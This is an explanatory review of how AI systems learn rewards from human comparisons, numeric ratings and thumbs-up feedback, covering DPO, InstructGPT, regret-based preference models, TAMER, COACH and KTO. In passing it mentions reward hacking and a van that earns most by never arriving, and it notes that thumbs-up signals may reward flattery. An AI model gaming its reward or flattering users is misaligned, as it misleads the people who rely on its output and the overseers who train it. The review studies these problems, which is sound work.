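"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" tested DPO against the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO on summaries of Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the win rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. Human judges comparing the two methods' Reddit summaries preferred DPO's 58% of the time.

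These models had at most 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so the results are weak evidence about much larger models. DPO in this form learns only from responses that raters have compared, whereas a separate reward model can score new responses to new prompts.

### The founding experiments

Christiano and colleagues first tested comparisons on tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the system and used only to grade it. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human answers were at least half as efficient as perfect simulated answers, and sometimes equally efficient. On a task with a four-legged robot, human answers worked better than the simulated ones, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

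Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. In *Q\*bert*, the system never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game *Enduro*, it did better than the same learning algorithm trained on the true score. Random exploration rarely leads to overtaking another car, but raters rewarded any progress towards it.

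This evidence is weaker than it seems from the number of tasks. The results with human feedback come from a single training run per task, and one of the researchers answered the questions for two of the robot tasks.

The researchers then taught behaviour for which no reward existed. After 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do backflips repeatedly and land upright each time. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and the *Enduro* car learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers made all these comparisons themselves, so the results show that comparisons can convey a goal nobody has written as a formula, but they don't show that untrained raters could convey it as quickly.

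Language tasks needed more data. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports using 60,000 human labels for summarisation and about 5,000 for simpler tasks, such as continuing a text in a certain style. OpenAI's later *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those from a 12-billion-parameter model trained only on example summaries.

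Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from summaries to general instructions with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked several responses to each of 33,000 prompts. Another 31,000 prompts, without human labels, were used for reinforcement learning. The largest policy had 175 billion parameters, but the reward model had only 6 billion, because training a larger one could be unstable.

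Raters preferred the responses of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

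InstructGPT also learned from demonstrations, so the comparison with GPT-3 doesn't isolate the effect of the rankings. A version that learned only from demonstrations did better than GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt, but worse than the versions that also learned from rankings.

Training also made the policy worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by mixing ordinary pre-training text into the reinforcement learning stage.

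### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Pairwise comparison is still the standard way to train a reward model for a language model, according to *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026). DPO has become a common alternative to the full pipeline, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says it is simpler to implement and more stable to train.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many studies now use automatic raters instead of human ones to save money. It also notes that developers of reasoning models commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula to learn from comparisons.

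Robotics researchers also use AI raters. In *MAPL* (2026), a paper on walking robots, each prompt gives the AI rater 20 pairs of trajectories. The instructions tell it to weight accuracy in forward speed three times as heavily as accuracy in turning speed, and to consider the robot's gait only when both speeds are very close to their targets. With rules this detailed, the rater's answers mostly reflect preferences the engineers had already written down.

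### How little one answer tells

A choice between two options conveys at most one bit of information, which is why OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes the backflip as needing 900 bits of feedback, about as much data as 113 characters of plain text. This little feedback can be enough because the comparisons only have to identify the goal, and the robot learns how to move by practicing in the simulator.

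Most answers convey less than one bit, because raters make mistakes and because engineers can often guess the answer in advance. In the first section's towel example, with beta at 1, one answer raised the probability that the rater cares about neatness from 50% to 73%. That answer conveyed only 0.16 bits. With beta at 5, it would have conveyed 0.94 bits.

These figures give a rough minimum for the number of comparisons. Suppose engineers start with a million equally likely rewards. If every question split the remaining candidates in half, 20 answers from a perfect rater would identify the right one. At 0.16 bits per answer, it would take about 125 answers. A neural network can represent far more than a million rewards, which helps explain why real projects collect hundreds or thousands of comparisons, and sometimes tens of thousands.

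### Ties, rankings and degrees of preference

Adding a third option, "equal", raises the maximum information per answer to 1.58 bits. The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't cover ties, so Christiano and colleagues compromise by counting a tie as half a vote for each clip. The loss on a tie is 0.81 if the reward model predicts a gap of 1 and 0.69 if it predicts no gap, so ties pull the two rewards together. Forcing a choice has the same effect on average, but only over many answers, because each rater who sees no difference has to pick a clip at random.

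Raters can also rank several outputs at once. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. But the pairs aren't independent, because a ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. A full ranking of nine responses therefore contains at most 18.5 bits, rather than the 36 that independent pairs could hold.

This overlap caused overfitting when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. Each response appeared in as many as eight pairs, so after seeing the data once, the reward model had memorised its examples instead of learning a general pattern. The researchers solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, which also saved computation because the reward model had to read each response only once.

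Engineers can also ask the rater how much better the preferred output is. Suppose the reward for a fold is its neatness plus w times its speed, and engineers don't know w. One fold scores 2 for neatness and 1 for speed, and the other scores 1 and 2, so the first fold's reward is higher by 1 − w. If the rater says only that the neater fold is better, engineers learn that w is probably below 1. If the rater also moves a slider to show a gap of 0.5, engineers can estimate that w is 0.5.

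Bıyık developed this kind of scaled comparison for robots, and points out that a slider pushed to its limit gives only a bound, as an ordinary comparison does. The method also requires people to use the slider consistently, so it shares some of the difficulties of numeric ratings.

Clip length also matters. Christiano and colleagues found that with longer clips, the reward model learned more per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent much of their time working out what was going on. The researchers therefore chose the shortest length beyond which the time people took grew in proportion to clip length.

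### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Engineers can also reduce the number of answers they need by choosing pairs carefully. If the reward model already predicts with near certainty whether a person will prefer a folded towel to a crumpled one, asking adds little information. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* recommends asking about pairs whose predicted rewards are close, because those answers are the hardest to predict.

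An unpredictable answer is not always informative, though. If two folds are equally good, the rater chooses at random, and the engineers can't predict the choice however much they learn. A better measure of a question is how much its answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward. Bıyık uses this measure to choose questions for robots. It favours pairs for which plausible rewards lead to firm but opposite predictions, such as a neat, slow fold and a quick, loose one.

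An approximation that takes little compute is to train several reward models and ask people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions differ. Christiano and colleagues did this with three models, choosing from ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, but on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

Recent results are more encouraging. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that choosing pairs adaptively gave clear gains over choosing them at random when human answers were scarce. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) estimates each response's quality and how uncertain that estimate is, and uses both to choose the next pairs to label. Its datasets produced strong results with fewer labels.

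Engineers can choose which rater to ask as well as which pair to show. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes methods that give each rater a separate beta and select the pair and the rater together. It cautions that many selection methods rely on simplified approximations of the reward model, and that researchers haven't fully studied how accurate these approximations are for deep networks.

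### What do people judge in a robot clip?

To apply the Bradley-Terry formula to clips, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare the total reward in each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) dispute this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall when the clip ends. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape has reduced the reward so far, so the clip of the car about to crash has the higher total, but most people would probably prefer the other clip.

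They propose that people judge how good the decisions were. Their measure is regret, the amount by which the decisions in a clip reduced the best total reward available. When actions have predictable results:

regret = best total available at the start − (reward during the clip + best total still available at the end)

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per step and starts 10 steps from its destination, so its best possible total is −10. In one clip, it drives two steps towards the destination. It loses 2 points but can still finish with −10, so its regret is 0. In another clip, it drives two steps away. It also loses 2 points, but it is now 12 steps from the destination and can finish with −14 at best, so its regret is 4. Because the summed rewards are equal, a model based on them predicts that people will split evenly between the clips. A model based on regret predicts that 98% will prefer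 the first clip.

Knox and colleagues tested both theories with 50 people, who learned the rules of a delivery game and made 1,812 comparisons. The regret formula gave people's actual answers a typical probability of about 57% (an average loss of 0.57), compared with 54% for summed reward (0.62) and 50% for guessing (0.69). Regret describes these answers better, but neither formula predicts them well. Assuming regret also led to near-optimal driving more often when the set of answers was small, while both assumptions led to it when the set was large.

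Summed reward has another weakness. Adding a constant to the reward for every step raises the sums for two clips of equal length by the same amount, so the predicted preferences stay the same, but it can change which behaviour earns the most reward. Adding 2, for example, turns the van's loss of 1 point per step into a gain of 1, so the van now earns most by never arriving. Christiano and colleagues avoided such problems by removing endings that depended on the system's behaviour. Regret distinguishes the two rewards, because driving away from the destination is a mistake under the original reward but not under the new one.

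But regret is harder to use. Calculating it requires finding the best possible behaviour under every reward that the training program tries. The theory also assumes that raters can recognise good decisions, which is doubtful when they know little about the task.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, offer an explanation for why systems that assume people judge summed reward succeed even if people actually judge decisions. Such a system learns how much worse each action is than the best one available, and then treats this as the reward. The best action in every situation scores 0 and all the others score less, so the policy with the highest total reward is still the right one. Estimation errors can change which policy that is. For example, if a series of actions that leads back to its starting point has an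 estimated total slightly above 0, repeating it forever can produce a higher total reward than the right policy.

How researchers ask also affects what people judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues showed groups of about 40 people either the summed reward or the regret beside each clip. People's choices became more consistent with the number shown, although nobody had told them to use it. Training people to calculate one of the two quantities also shifted their choices towards it, but the training in regret had no measurable effect when they moved to a different game. The researchers suspect that people were tired by then. Rewording the question also changed the answers in some settings.

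Other researchers have proposed theories in between. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) models people as judging a clip by the reward within it plus the reward they expect afterward. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise that requires raters to know less about the task than regret does. The choice of theory also affects experiments with simulated raters. Many simulated raters choose the clip with the higher total reward, but *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids this method because the resulting labels don't match human judgments.

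The dispute has mattered less for chatbots because training usually treats a whole response as a single action. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the competing theories make largely the same predictions in that case. Their predictions differ again when a language model carries out a long task in many steps and a rater sees only some of them.

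## How does a system learn from numeric ratings?

A person can give a numeric rating after seeing only one output. Someone reading a translated web page can score it, whereas a comparison requires a second translation and a reader willing to read both. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) argues that developers can't realistically expect people who use a chatbot or a commercial translation system to do more than rate the output they see.

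The hard part is deciding what the score means. Engineers treat it either as a measurement or as a category.

### Scores as measurements

The simplest treatment is regression, which trains the reward model to predict the score itself:

loss = average over all rated outputs of (score − predicted reward)²

The loss is the squared error used in behaviour cloning, with a rater's score in place of an operator's command. When several raters score the same answer, the prediction with the lowest loss is the average of their scores.

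Regression determines the level of the rewards as well as the gaps between them. Adding 5 to every reward would make a regression model's predictions wrong but leave those of the Bradley-Terry model unchanged, because they depend only on the gaps. Ratings can therefore show that two answers are both terrible, which a comparison between them cannot.

Squared error treats every step on the scale as equally large, but raters' instructions often contradict this. For *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues asked bilingual experts to score translated product titles on eBay. A score of 1 meant an error bad enough to mislead a shopper about the product. A 4 meant that all the information was correct, and a 5 that the title also read fluently. Going from 1 to 2 removes a serious error, while going from 4 to 5 only improves fluency.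 Regression counts each change as one point, so a system would gain more by making two accurate titles fluent than by making one misleading title less harmful.

### Scores as categories

The ordered-logit model allows the steps between grades to be unequal. It assumes that a rater forms a noisy impression of an output's value and reports the grade whose range contains that impression. The boundaries between the ranges are called cutpoints. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses this model for the ratings in a method that learns one reward from several kinds of feedback.

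P(grade) = F(upper cutpoint − value) − F(lower cutpoint − value)

F(x) is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x)), the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. The second term is 0 for the lowest grade, which has no lower cutpoint, and the first term is 1 for the highest grade, which has no upper cutpoint.

Suppose the grades are poor, fair and good, with cutpoints at −1 and 1, and an output has a true value of 0.5. The chance of "poor" is F(−1.5), or 18%. The chance of "fair" is F(0.5) − F(−1.5), or 44%, which leaves 38% for "good".

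| True value | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 44% | 38% |
| 2 | 5% | 22% | 73% |

Training adjusts the predicted values to make the raters' actual grades more likely. It can also adjust the cutpoints, which need not be evenly spaced. For example, on a five-point scale with cutpoints at −4, −1, 0 and 1, a grade of 2 covers a range of values three times as wide as a grade of 4.

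The model infers the spacing between grades from how often they are mixed among similar titles. If similar titles often get a mixture of 4s and 5s but seldom a mixture of 1s and 2s, the model gives 4 and 5 similar values and 1 and 2 very different values. This inference depends on the assumed shape of the noise, as it does in the Bradley-Terry model.

Researchers disagree about how to treat ratings. Baur and colleagues regard ratings as ordinal, meaning they give only an order. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) call their five-point ratings cardinal and use regression.

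### Strict and generous raters

Two people can agree on how answers compare and still give them different scores. Suppose a generous rater gives three answers 3, 4 and 5, while a strict rater gives them 1, 2 and 3. If both raters score every answer, the averages are 2, 3 and 4, which keeps the answers in the same order. But if the generous rater scores only the worst answer and the strict rater scores only the best, both answers get a 3.

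Standardisation removes this difference:

standardised score = (score − rater's average) ÷ rater's standard deviation

The generous rater's average is 4 and the strict rater's is 2. Both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1, so both become −1, 0 and 1.

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler standardised ratings from 16 university students, who had rated English translations of German sentences from TED talks. This raised agreement between the students from 0.23 to 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was still low because standardisation corrects for a rater's general severity but not for inconsistency or real differences of opinion.

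Standardising can also remove real differences in quality, because setting every rater's average to zero assumes that they all saw equally good outputs. If one rater happened to get mostly bad translations, standardising would make those translations look average.

The students' ratings were still good enough to improve a translation system. The researchers measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. The system started at 27.0. Training it directly on the ratings of 800 translations raised its score to 27.5, and training it with a reward model learned from those ratings raised its score to 28.1. The reward model helped because it could score the new translations the system produced during training. But the reward model also learned from 90,000 translations that a program had scored, and these supplied about four-fifths of its training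 batches.

### 148,000 ratings that didn't help

The eBay study had far more ratings and a worse result. Shoppers on eBay's Spanish site could hover over a translated title to see the English original and rate the translation from one to five stars. Kreutzer and colleagues collected about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles.

Three experts then scored 1,000 of the titles. They agreed with one another only slightly (0.12), and their average scores had no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05). Three other annotators reviewed 2,000 of the shoppers' ratings and agreed with only 42%.

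The translation system had a BLEU score of 28.4 before training on the ratings. Afterwards it scored 28.2 with one method and 28.4 with another. The first method still produced 28.2 when the researchers assigned the ratings to titles at random. A very similar method had gained half a point from 800 translations rated by the students, so a shortage of ratings was not the problem.

The researchers suggest several explanations. Nobody told shoppers what the stars meant, and some may have been rating the product, its photograph or their purchase instead of the translation. Shoppers gave the translated title of a packet of bean seeds an average of 1.0, while the experts gave it 4.66. Half of the titles had only five-star ratings or an average that came to five, so there was little variation to learn from.

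The system had previously trained on other kinds of text, and it benefited from seeing product titles, however their translations were rated. Imitating only the five-star translations gave a much better BLEU score of 34.4, but imitating a random selection of the same size gave 34.2, and imitating all the translations gave 34.5.

Search behaviour was more useful. When a shopper searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, eBay recorded the search along with the title. The researchers rewarded the system for using words from the search in its translation. For example, if someone had searched for "candado" (lock), a title with that word received a higher reward than one with "cerradura", another word for lock.

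With this reward, 68% of the words in the translated titles matched shoppers' searches, up from 63% when the system only imitated the clicked titles. BLEU barely rose, from 34.4 to 34.5. The search signal therefore mainly led the system to use shoppers' vocabulary. The researchers also had to keep training it to imitate whole titles, because otherwise it would have learned to output only search words.

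A search followed by a click reveals what a shopper was looking for, while a star rating requires the shopper to judge a translation for no personal benefit. The study shows that engineers should check a sample of ratings before relying on a large collection. It covers only one website and one type of text, often little more than a string of keywords, so it doesn't show that all user ratings are useless.

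### Scoring a system while it acts

Trainers can also give scores while a system is acting. In TAMER, the system that people trained to play Tetris, Knox and Stone assumed that a trainer had considered an action's long-term effects before pressing a key to rate it. The program therefore chose its next action by predicted approval alone, instead of adding up future rewards as reinforcement learning does. If the trainer kept disapproving of an action, its predicted approval eventually fell below another action's, and the program switched to that one. The program didn't change its predictions when the trainer gave no feedback, since the trainer might just have stopped paying attention.

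Faster tasks make it unclear which action a key press refers to. Knox and Stone also tested TAMER on a simulated car that had to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out. The car acted about every 0.15 seconds, too fast for anyone to respond to a single action. The program spread the credit for each key press evenly over the roughly three actions the car had taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

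Over 20 attempts, cars trained by 19 people took less total time on average than those trained by a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, although the better-tuned version of that algorithm caught up after about five attempts. *Deep TAMER* (2017) later extended the method to neural networks and stored the feedback so the program could learn from each signal many times.

TAMER assumes that a score depends only on the situation and the action. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that the score also depends on what the trainer has seen the learner do before. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares. The workers scored each step on a slider from −50 to 50.

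The researchers had secretly fixed the dog's behaviour. In the third and last round, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. In the first two rounds, some dogs had walked straight across the green squares, some had taken the roundabout route, and some had taken the shortest safe one. For the same first step in the last round, the average scores were:

| The dog's earlier behaviour | Average score |
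|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | 9.8 |
| Took the roundabout route | −18.3 |
| Took the shortest safe route | −10.8 |

People rewarded the roundabout route when it was an improvement and punished it when it was not. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such scores resemble the advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

advantage = expected total reward after this action − expected total reward from the learner's current policy

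Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 2, the roundabout route 5 and the shortest safe route 8. The roundabout route has an advantage of 3 for a dog that usually crosses the squares, 0 for one that already takes it, and −3 for one that takes the shortest safe route. The advantage of any good action shrinks towards zero as the learner adopts it, which would explain why trainers give less praise over time.

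The experiment only partly supports this formula. The formula predicts a score near zero for dogs that had already taken the roundabout route, but people gave those dogs the lowest average score. That average was not statistically significantly different from the average for dogs that knew the shortest route.

MacGlashan and colleagues built a method called COACH on this idea. It uses the trainer's score in place of the advantage, making an action more likely after a positive score and less likely after a negative one. One of the researchers used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned only the three simplest and tended to forget what it had learned earlier.

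In one test, the trainer taught the robot to stay still near a ball by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession, which TAMER added up into one large score. Later, the trainer rewarded the robot once for staying still, and it drove off. The single reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying still until it fell below the estimate for driving forward. COACH doesn't have this problem, because any positive score makes the action more likely. But the test used one expert trainer, so it is weak evidence of how other people would fare with either method.

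The dog experiment also points to a problem with regression on scores from a long training run. A rater may give a robot a 7 for its first wobbly steps and a 5 for a much better walk a week later. A reward model fitted to both scores as given would learn to score the wobbly steps higher.

### Rating clips of behaviour

Rating recorded clips avoids the problem of reaction time. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed people clips lasting one to two seconds and trained a reward model on their ratings. The reward model predicts a total reward for each clip, and the training program rescales these totals to between 0 and 1. It then sets the boundaries between ratings so that each rating's range contains as many clips as the person gave that rating.

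Suppose a person rates ten clips and calls six of them bad, three fair and one good. The program sorts the clips from lowest to highest predicted reward and puts boundaries after the sixth and ninth clips. If the clip that the person called good is ranked fifth, it falls in the bad range, and training raises its predicted reward. The boundaries depend on how many clips the rater puts in each category, so a stricter rater gets higher boundaries.

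Twenty people tested the method on three simulated robot tasks, with six or seven people per task. Each spent 30 minutes rating clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs. They made about 14 ratings a minute, compared with 8.7 comparisons, and found rating less demanding. On the two tasks with a measurable score, policies trained on ratings did about as well as or better than those trained on comparisons. The advantage was clearest among the three best participants for each method, but this is weak evidence because those participants were selected by their results.

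A separate test suggests that the number of grades matters. One of the researchers rated clips of a running robot on scales with two to eight grades. Scales with three to seven grades worked better than those with two or eight. Each scale had only three training runs, so the result is a rough guide.

White and colleagues point out that some grades may be much rarer than others. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, when they used Google's Gemini model as the rater instead of people. Early in training, nearly every clip is bad, so a training batch may contain no other grade. The program then can't place the boundaries between grades sensibly, and the reward model learns to rate everything as bad. The researchers made sure every batch included all the available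 grades and gave rare grades more weight.

They also changed the loss to allow for Gemini's mistakes. The usual loss, −log P(the rater's grade), has no upper limit, so a single label can have a large effect if the model gives it a very low probability. Their replacement is the sum of the absolute errors in the predicted probabilities, and this sum can't exceed 2 for one clip. With these changes, the method trained better policies than earlier methods that used AI feedback, but we can't tell from this how well it would work with human raters.

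Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, did away with the boundaries. They object that White and colleagues' loss pulls all clips with the same grade towards one value, even though some good clips may be much better than others. Their method, R4, takes one clip from each grade, ranks the clips by predicted reward, and compares the ranks with the grades:

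loss = average of (rank − grade)²

Suppose a bad clip (grade 0), a fair one (1) and a good one (2) have predicted rewards of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, which give them ranks of 1, 0 and 2. The model ranks the bad clip above the fair one, so the loss is (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3, or 0.67. True ranks change only in whole steps, so they don't show whether a small adjustment to the model helps. R4 therefore uses approximate ranks that change gradually.

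Kharyal and colleagues proved that if raters make no mistakes, the loss is lowest for exactly those rewards that rank every clip above all clips with lower grades. Real raters make mistakes, but R4 also did better than White and colleagues' method in a study with human raters on two robot tasks. In training with live feedback, R4 can split the lowest grade into finer ones while most clips are poor, then merge them once the robot improves.

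R4 uses only the order that ratings imply, but a few ratings can order many pairs. If a person rates six clips bad, three fair and one good, those ten ratings put 27 pairs of clips in order. As with full rankings, the pairs share clips, so they contain less information than 27 separate comparisons could.

### Several scores for one answer

Developers of language models sometimes ask for several scores per answer. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, for instance, has separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model can predict each score by regression, and engineers then combine the predictions:

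reward = w₁ × correctness + w₂ × helpfulness − w₃ × verbosity

A person may prefer one answer about ibuprofen to another because it is more accurate or because it is shorter, and a single comparison doesn't show which. Separate scores for accuracy and length do, and engineers can later change the weight given to each score without collecting new ratings. But someone still has to choose the weights, which means deciding how much extra length to accept for a more accurate answer.

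### Learning from a thumbs-up

DPO can't learn from a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because it needs a second response to the same prompt. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) solved this by comparing each response with a baseline instead.

As in DPO, the reward r comes from the policy itself: it is the logarithm of the policy's probability of the response divided by the starting model's. The baseline z is the average of r over the responses the policy would now give, so it measures how far the policy has drifted overall. With F as the same curve as before:

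loss for an approved response = 1 − F(c × (r − z))

loss for a rejected response = 1 − F(c × (z − r))

The constant c controls how quickly the loss levels off. Suppose c is 1. Before training, r and z are both 0, so the loss is 0.5. If training doubles the probability of an approved response while z stays at 0, r rises to 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.33. But if the policy has drifted enough to raise z to 0.69 as well, the loss is 0.5 again. Indiscriminate changes to the policy therefore do little to reduce the loss, and the policy has to learn what sets approved responses apart.

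KTO estimates z by pairing each prompt in a training batch with the response to a different prompt, because calculating z exactly would mean generating many new responses.

KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. In their experiments with money, people typically weighed losses about twice as heavily as gains. KTO can also weight rejected responses more heavily, but its default weights are equal. Ethayarajh and colleagues accept that people almost certainly judge text differently from gambles, so prospect theory isn't strong evidence for the formula it inspired.

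While DPO adjusts the policy most for pairs in the wrong order, KTO makes almost no adjustment for a response whose r is far above or below the baseline. This protects KTO from mislabelled examples, such as an accidental thumbs-up, but may also cause it to ignore correct labels that are hard to learn from. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore expect DPO to do better when comparisons are clean and consistent, and KTO when they are noisy or contradictory.

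KTO can also handle very unequal numbers of approvals and rejections. If there is one approved response for every ten rejected ones, the researchers recommend giving each approved response 10 to 15 times the weight. In one experiment, they discarded 90% of the approved responses, and KTO still did better than DPO trained on all the data. If people scored responses on a longer scale, engineers can count scores above a threshold as approvals and those below it as rejections, with extra weight for extreme scores.

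KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, in comparisons judged mostly by GPT-4. *MR-Align* (2025) has since adapted KTO to make reasoning models more factual, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) uses it for models that refine a whole passage in stages instead of writing it word by word.

These results are weaker evidence about thumbs-up data than they might seem, because Ethayarajh and colleagues made their labels from comparisons. They marked the preferred response in each pair as approved and the other as rejected, even if both were good. To check that KTO didn't depend on pairs, they also trained a model with it on only one response per prompt. GPT-4 preferred that model's answers to the reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO. The difference was well within the margin of error, but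 matching DPO with 72% less data was still impressive. However, people who click a thumbs-up in a chatbot may, like eBay's shoppers, be reacting to something other than quality, including flattery.

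## Are people more consistent when they compare or when they score?

People are often somewhat more consistent when they compare two outputs than when they score each one separately. The advantage varies by task, and in some studies it is too small to distinguish from chance.

Consistency can mean that different people give the same judgment (inter-rater agreement) or that one person gives the same judgment twice (self-consistency). Judgments can be consistent in either sense and still be wrong. For example, raters who all prefer long answers will agree with one another even when the longer answer is worse.

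### An old belief and the arithmetic behind it

The belief that comparing is easier comes from psychophysics, the study of how physical quantities such as weight relate to what people perceive. Most people can tell which of two stones is heavier, but few can say what either weighs. In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a "law of comparative judgment", in which a choice depends on the difference between two values plus random error. Sun and colleagues consider the version with normally distributed error as an alternative to the Bradley-Terry formula.

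Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, cite studies in which comparing essays made teachers' marking more consistent. There is also a statistical reason to expect this. Suppose a rater scores two folded towels separately:

score = quality + error

Subtracting one score from the other estimates the difference in quality, but it doesn't remove the errors. If they are independent, their variances add up:

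variance of the difference = variance of the first error + variance of the second error

Suppose the neat fold is worth 7, the loose fold is worth 6, and the error in each score has a standard deviation of 1. The error in the difference then has a standard deviation of 1.41, and the neat fold gets the higher score 76% of the time. If the rater instead compares the two towels directly, and the error in that comparison has a standard deviation of 1, they pick the neat fold 84% of the time. But if that error also has a standard deviation of 1.41, comparing has no advantage over scoring.

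Comparing can reduce error because some causes of error affect both towels equally. A rater in a harsh mood may think less of both folds, but the difference between them stays the same. If the rater instead scores one towel on a good day and the other on a bad day, the change in mood adds to the error.

In exchange, the comparison gives less information than the two scores.

### Seven tasks with known and unknown answers

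If people compared things by first scoring each one in their heads, scores would be at least as good as comparisons, because anyone who has the scores can work out the order. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, point out that people may not compare this way. They tested the assumption in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

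In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 100 workers either to answer each question with a number or to pick the item with the larger number from each pair. They then converted the numeric answers into choices between consecutive items, counting a tie as half an error.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between two cities | 17% | 46% |
| Area of a circle | 6% | 18% |
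| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 31% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% |
| Relevance of an image to a search | 22% | 27% |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 13% | 17% |
| Quality of an advertising tagline | 29% | 31% |

The image relevance and tagline tasks have no right answers, so their error is how often workers disagreed with one another. Workers also finished the comparison version faster in all seven experiments.

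Comparing had the largest advantage for distances, where the order implied by people's numbers was little better than guesswork. Many people know which of two cities is further away without knowing either distance in miles. Comparing reduced the error by only five percentage points for relevance and two for taglines, the tasks most like judging a chatbot's answers.

The researchers then checked whether more accurate answers made up for the information that comparisons leave out. For three of the tasks, they repeatedly picked five workers from each group and used their answers to estimate the true values. Comparisons gave a lower average squared error than scores for distance (0.17 against 0.33) and pitch (0.44 against 0.51). Scores gave a slightly lower error for spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358). Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks.

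Shah and colleagues also analysed the choice mathematically. If n scores are spread evenly over d items, and each score has an error variance of σ², the best achievable result is:

average squared error per item = d × σ² ÷ n

As n grows, the error from comparisons shrinks in the same way, so collecting more data reduces both errors but doesn't change which method is better. The follow-up *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) states that comparisons are better if their error variance, multiplied by a factor that depends on the noise and on how widely the items vary in quality, is smaller than the error variance of scores.

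The 2014 proof doesn't locate the threshold precisely, because its upper limit on the error from comparisons is at least 400,000 times its lower limit. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the noise in a trial, by collecting a few judgments of each kind on items with known answers.

### If raters distort the scale

Besides making random errors, raters may spread their scores too far apart or bunch them too close together. In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) analysed what happens when a system treats such ratings as rewards. They studied problems where each situation calls for a single action, as when a chatbot answers one question.

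In the paper's main example, the average rating is the square of the true value. Two poor answers worth 0.1 and 0.2 then get average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, so the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03 and is harder to detect. Halving the policy's shortfall from the best possible reward can take 16 times as many ratings, but it takes only about four times as many comparisons if they follow the Bradley-Terry model without distortion.

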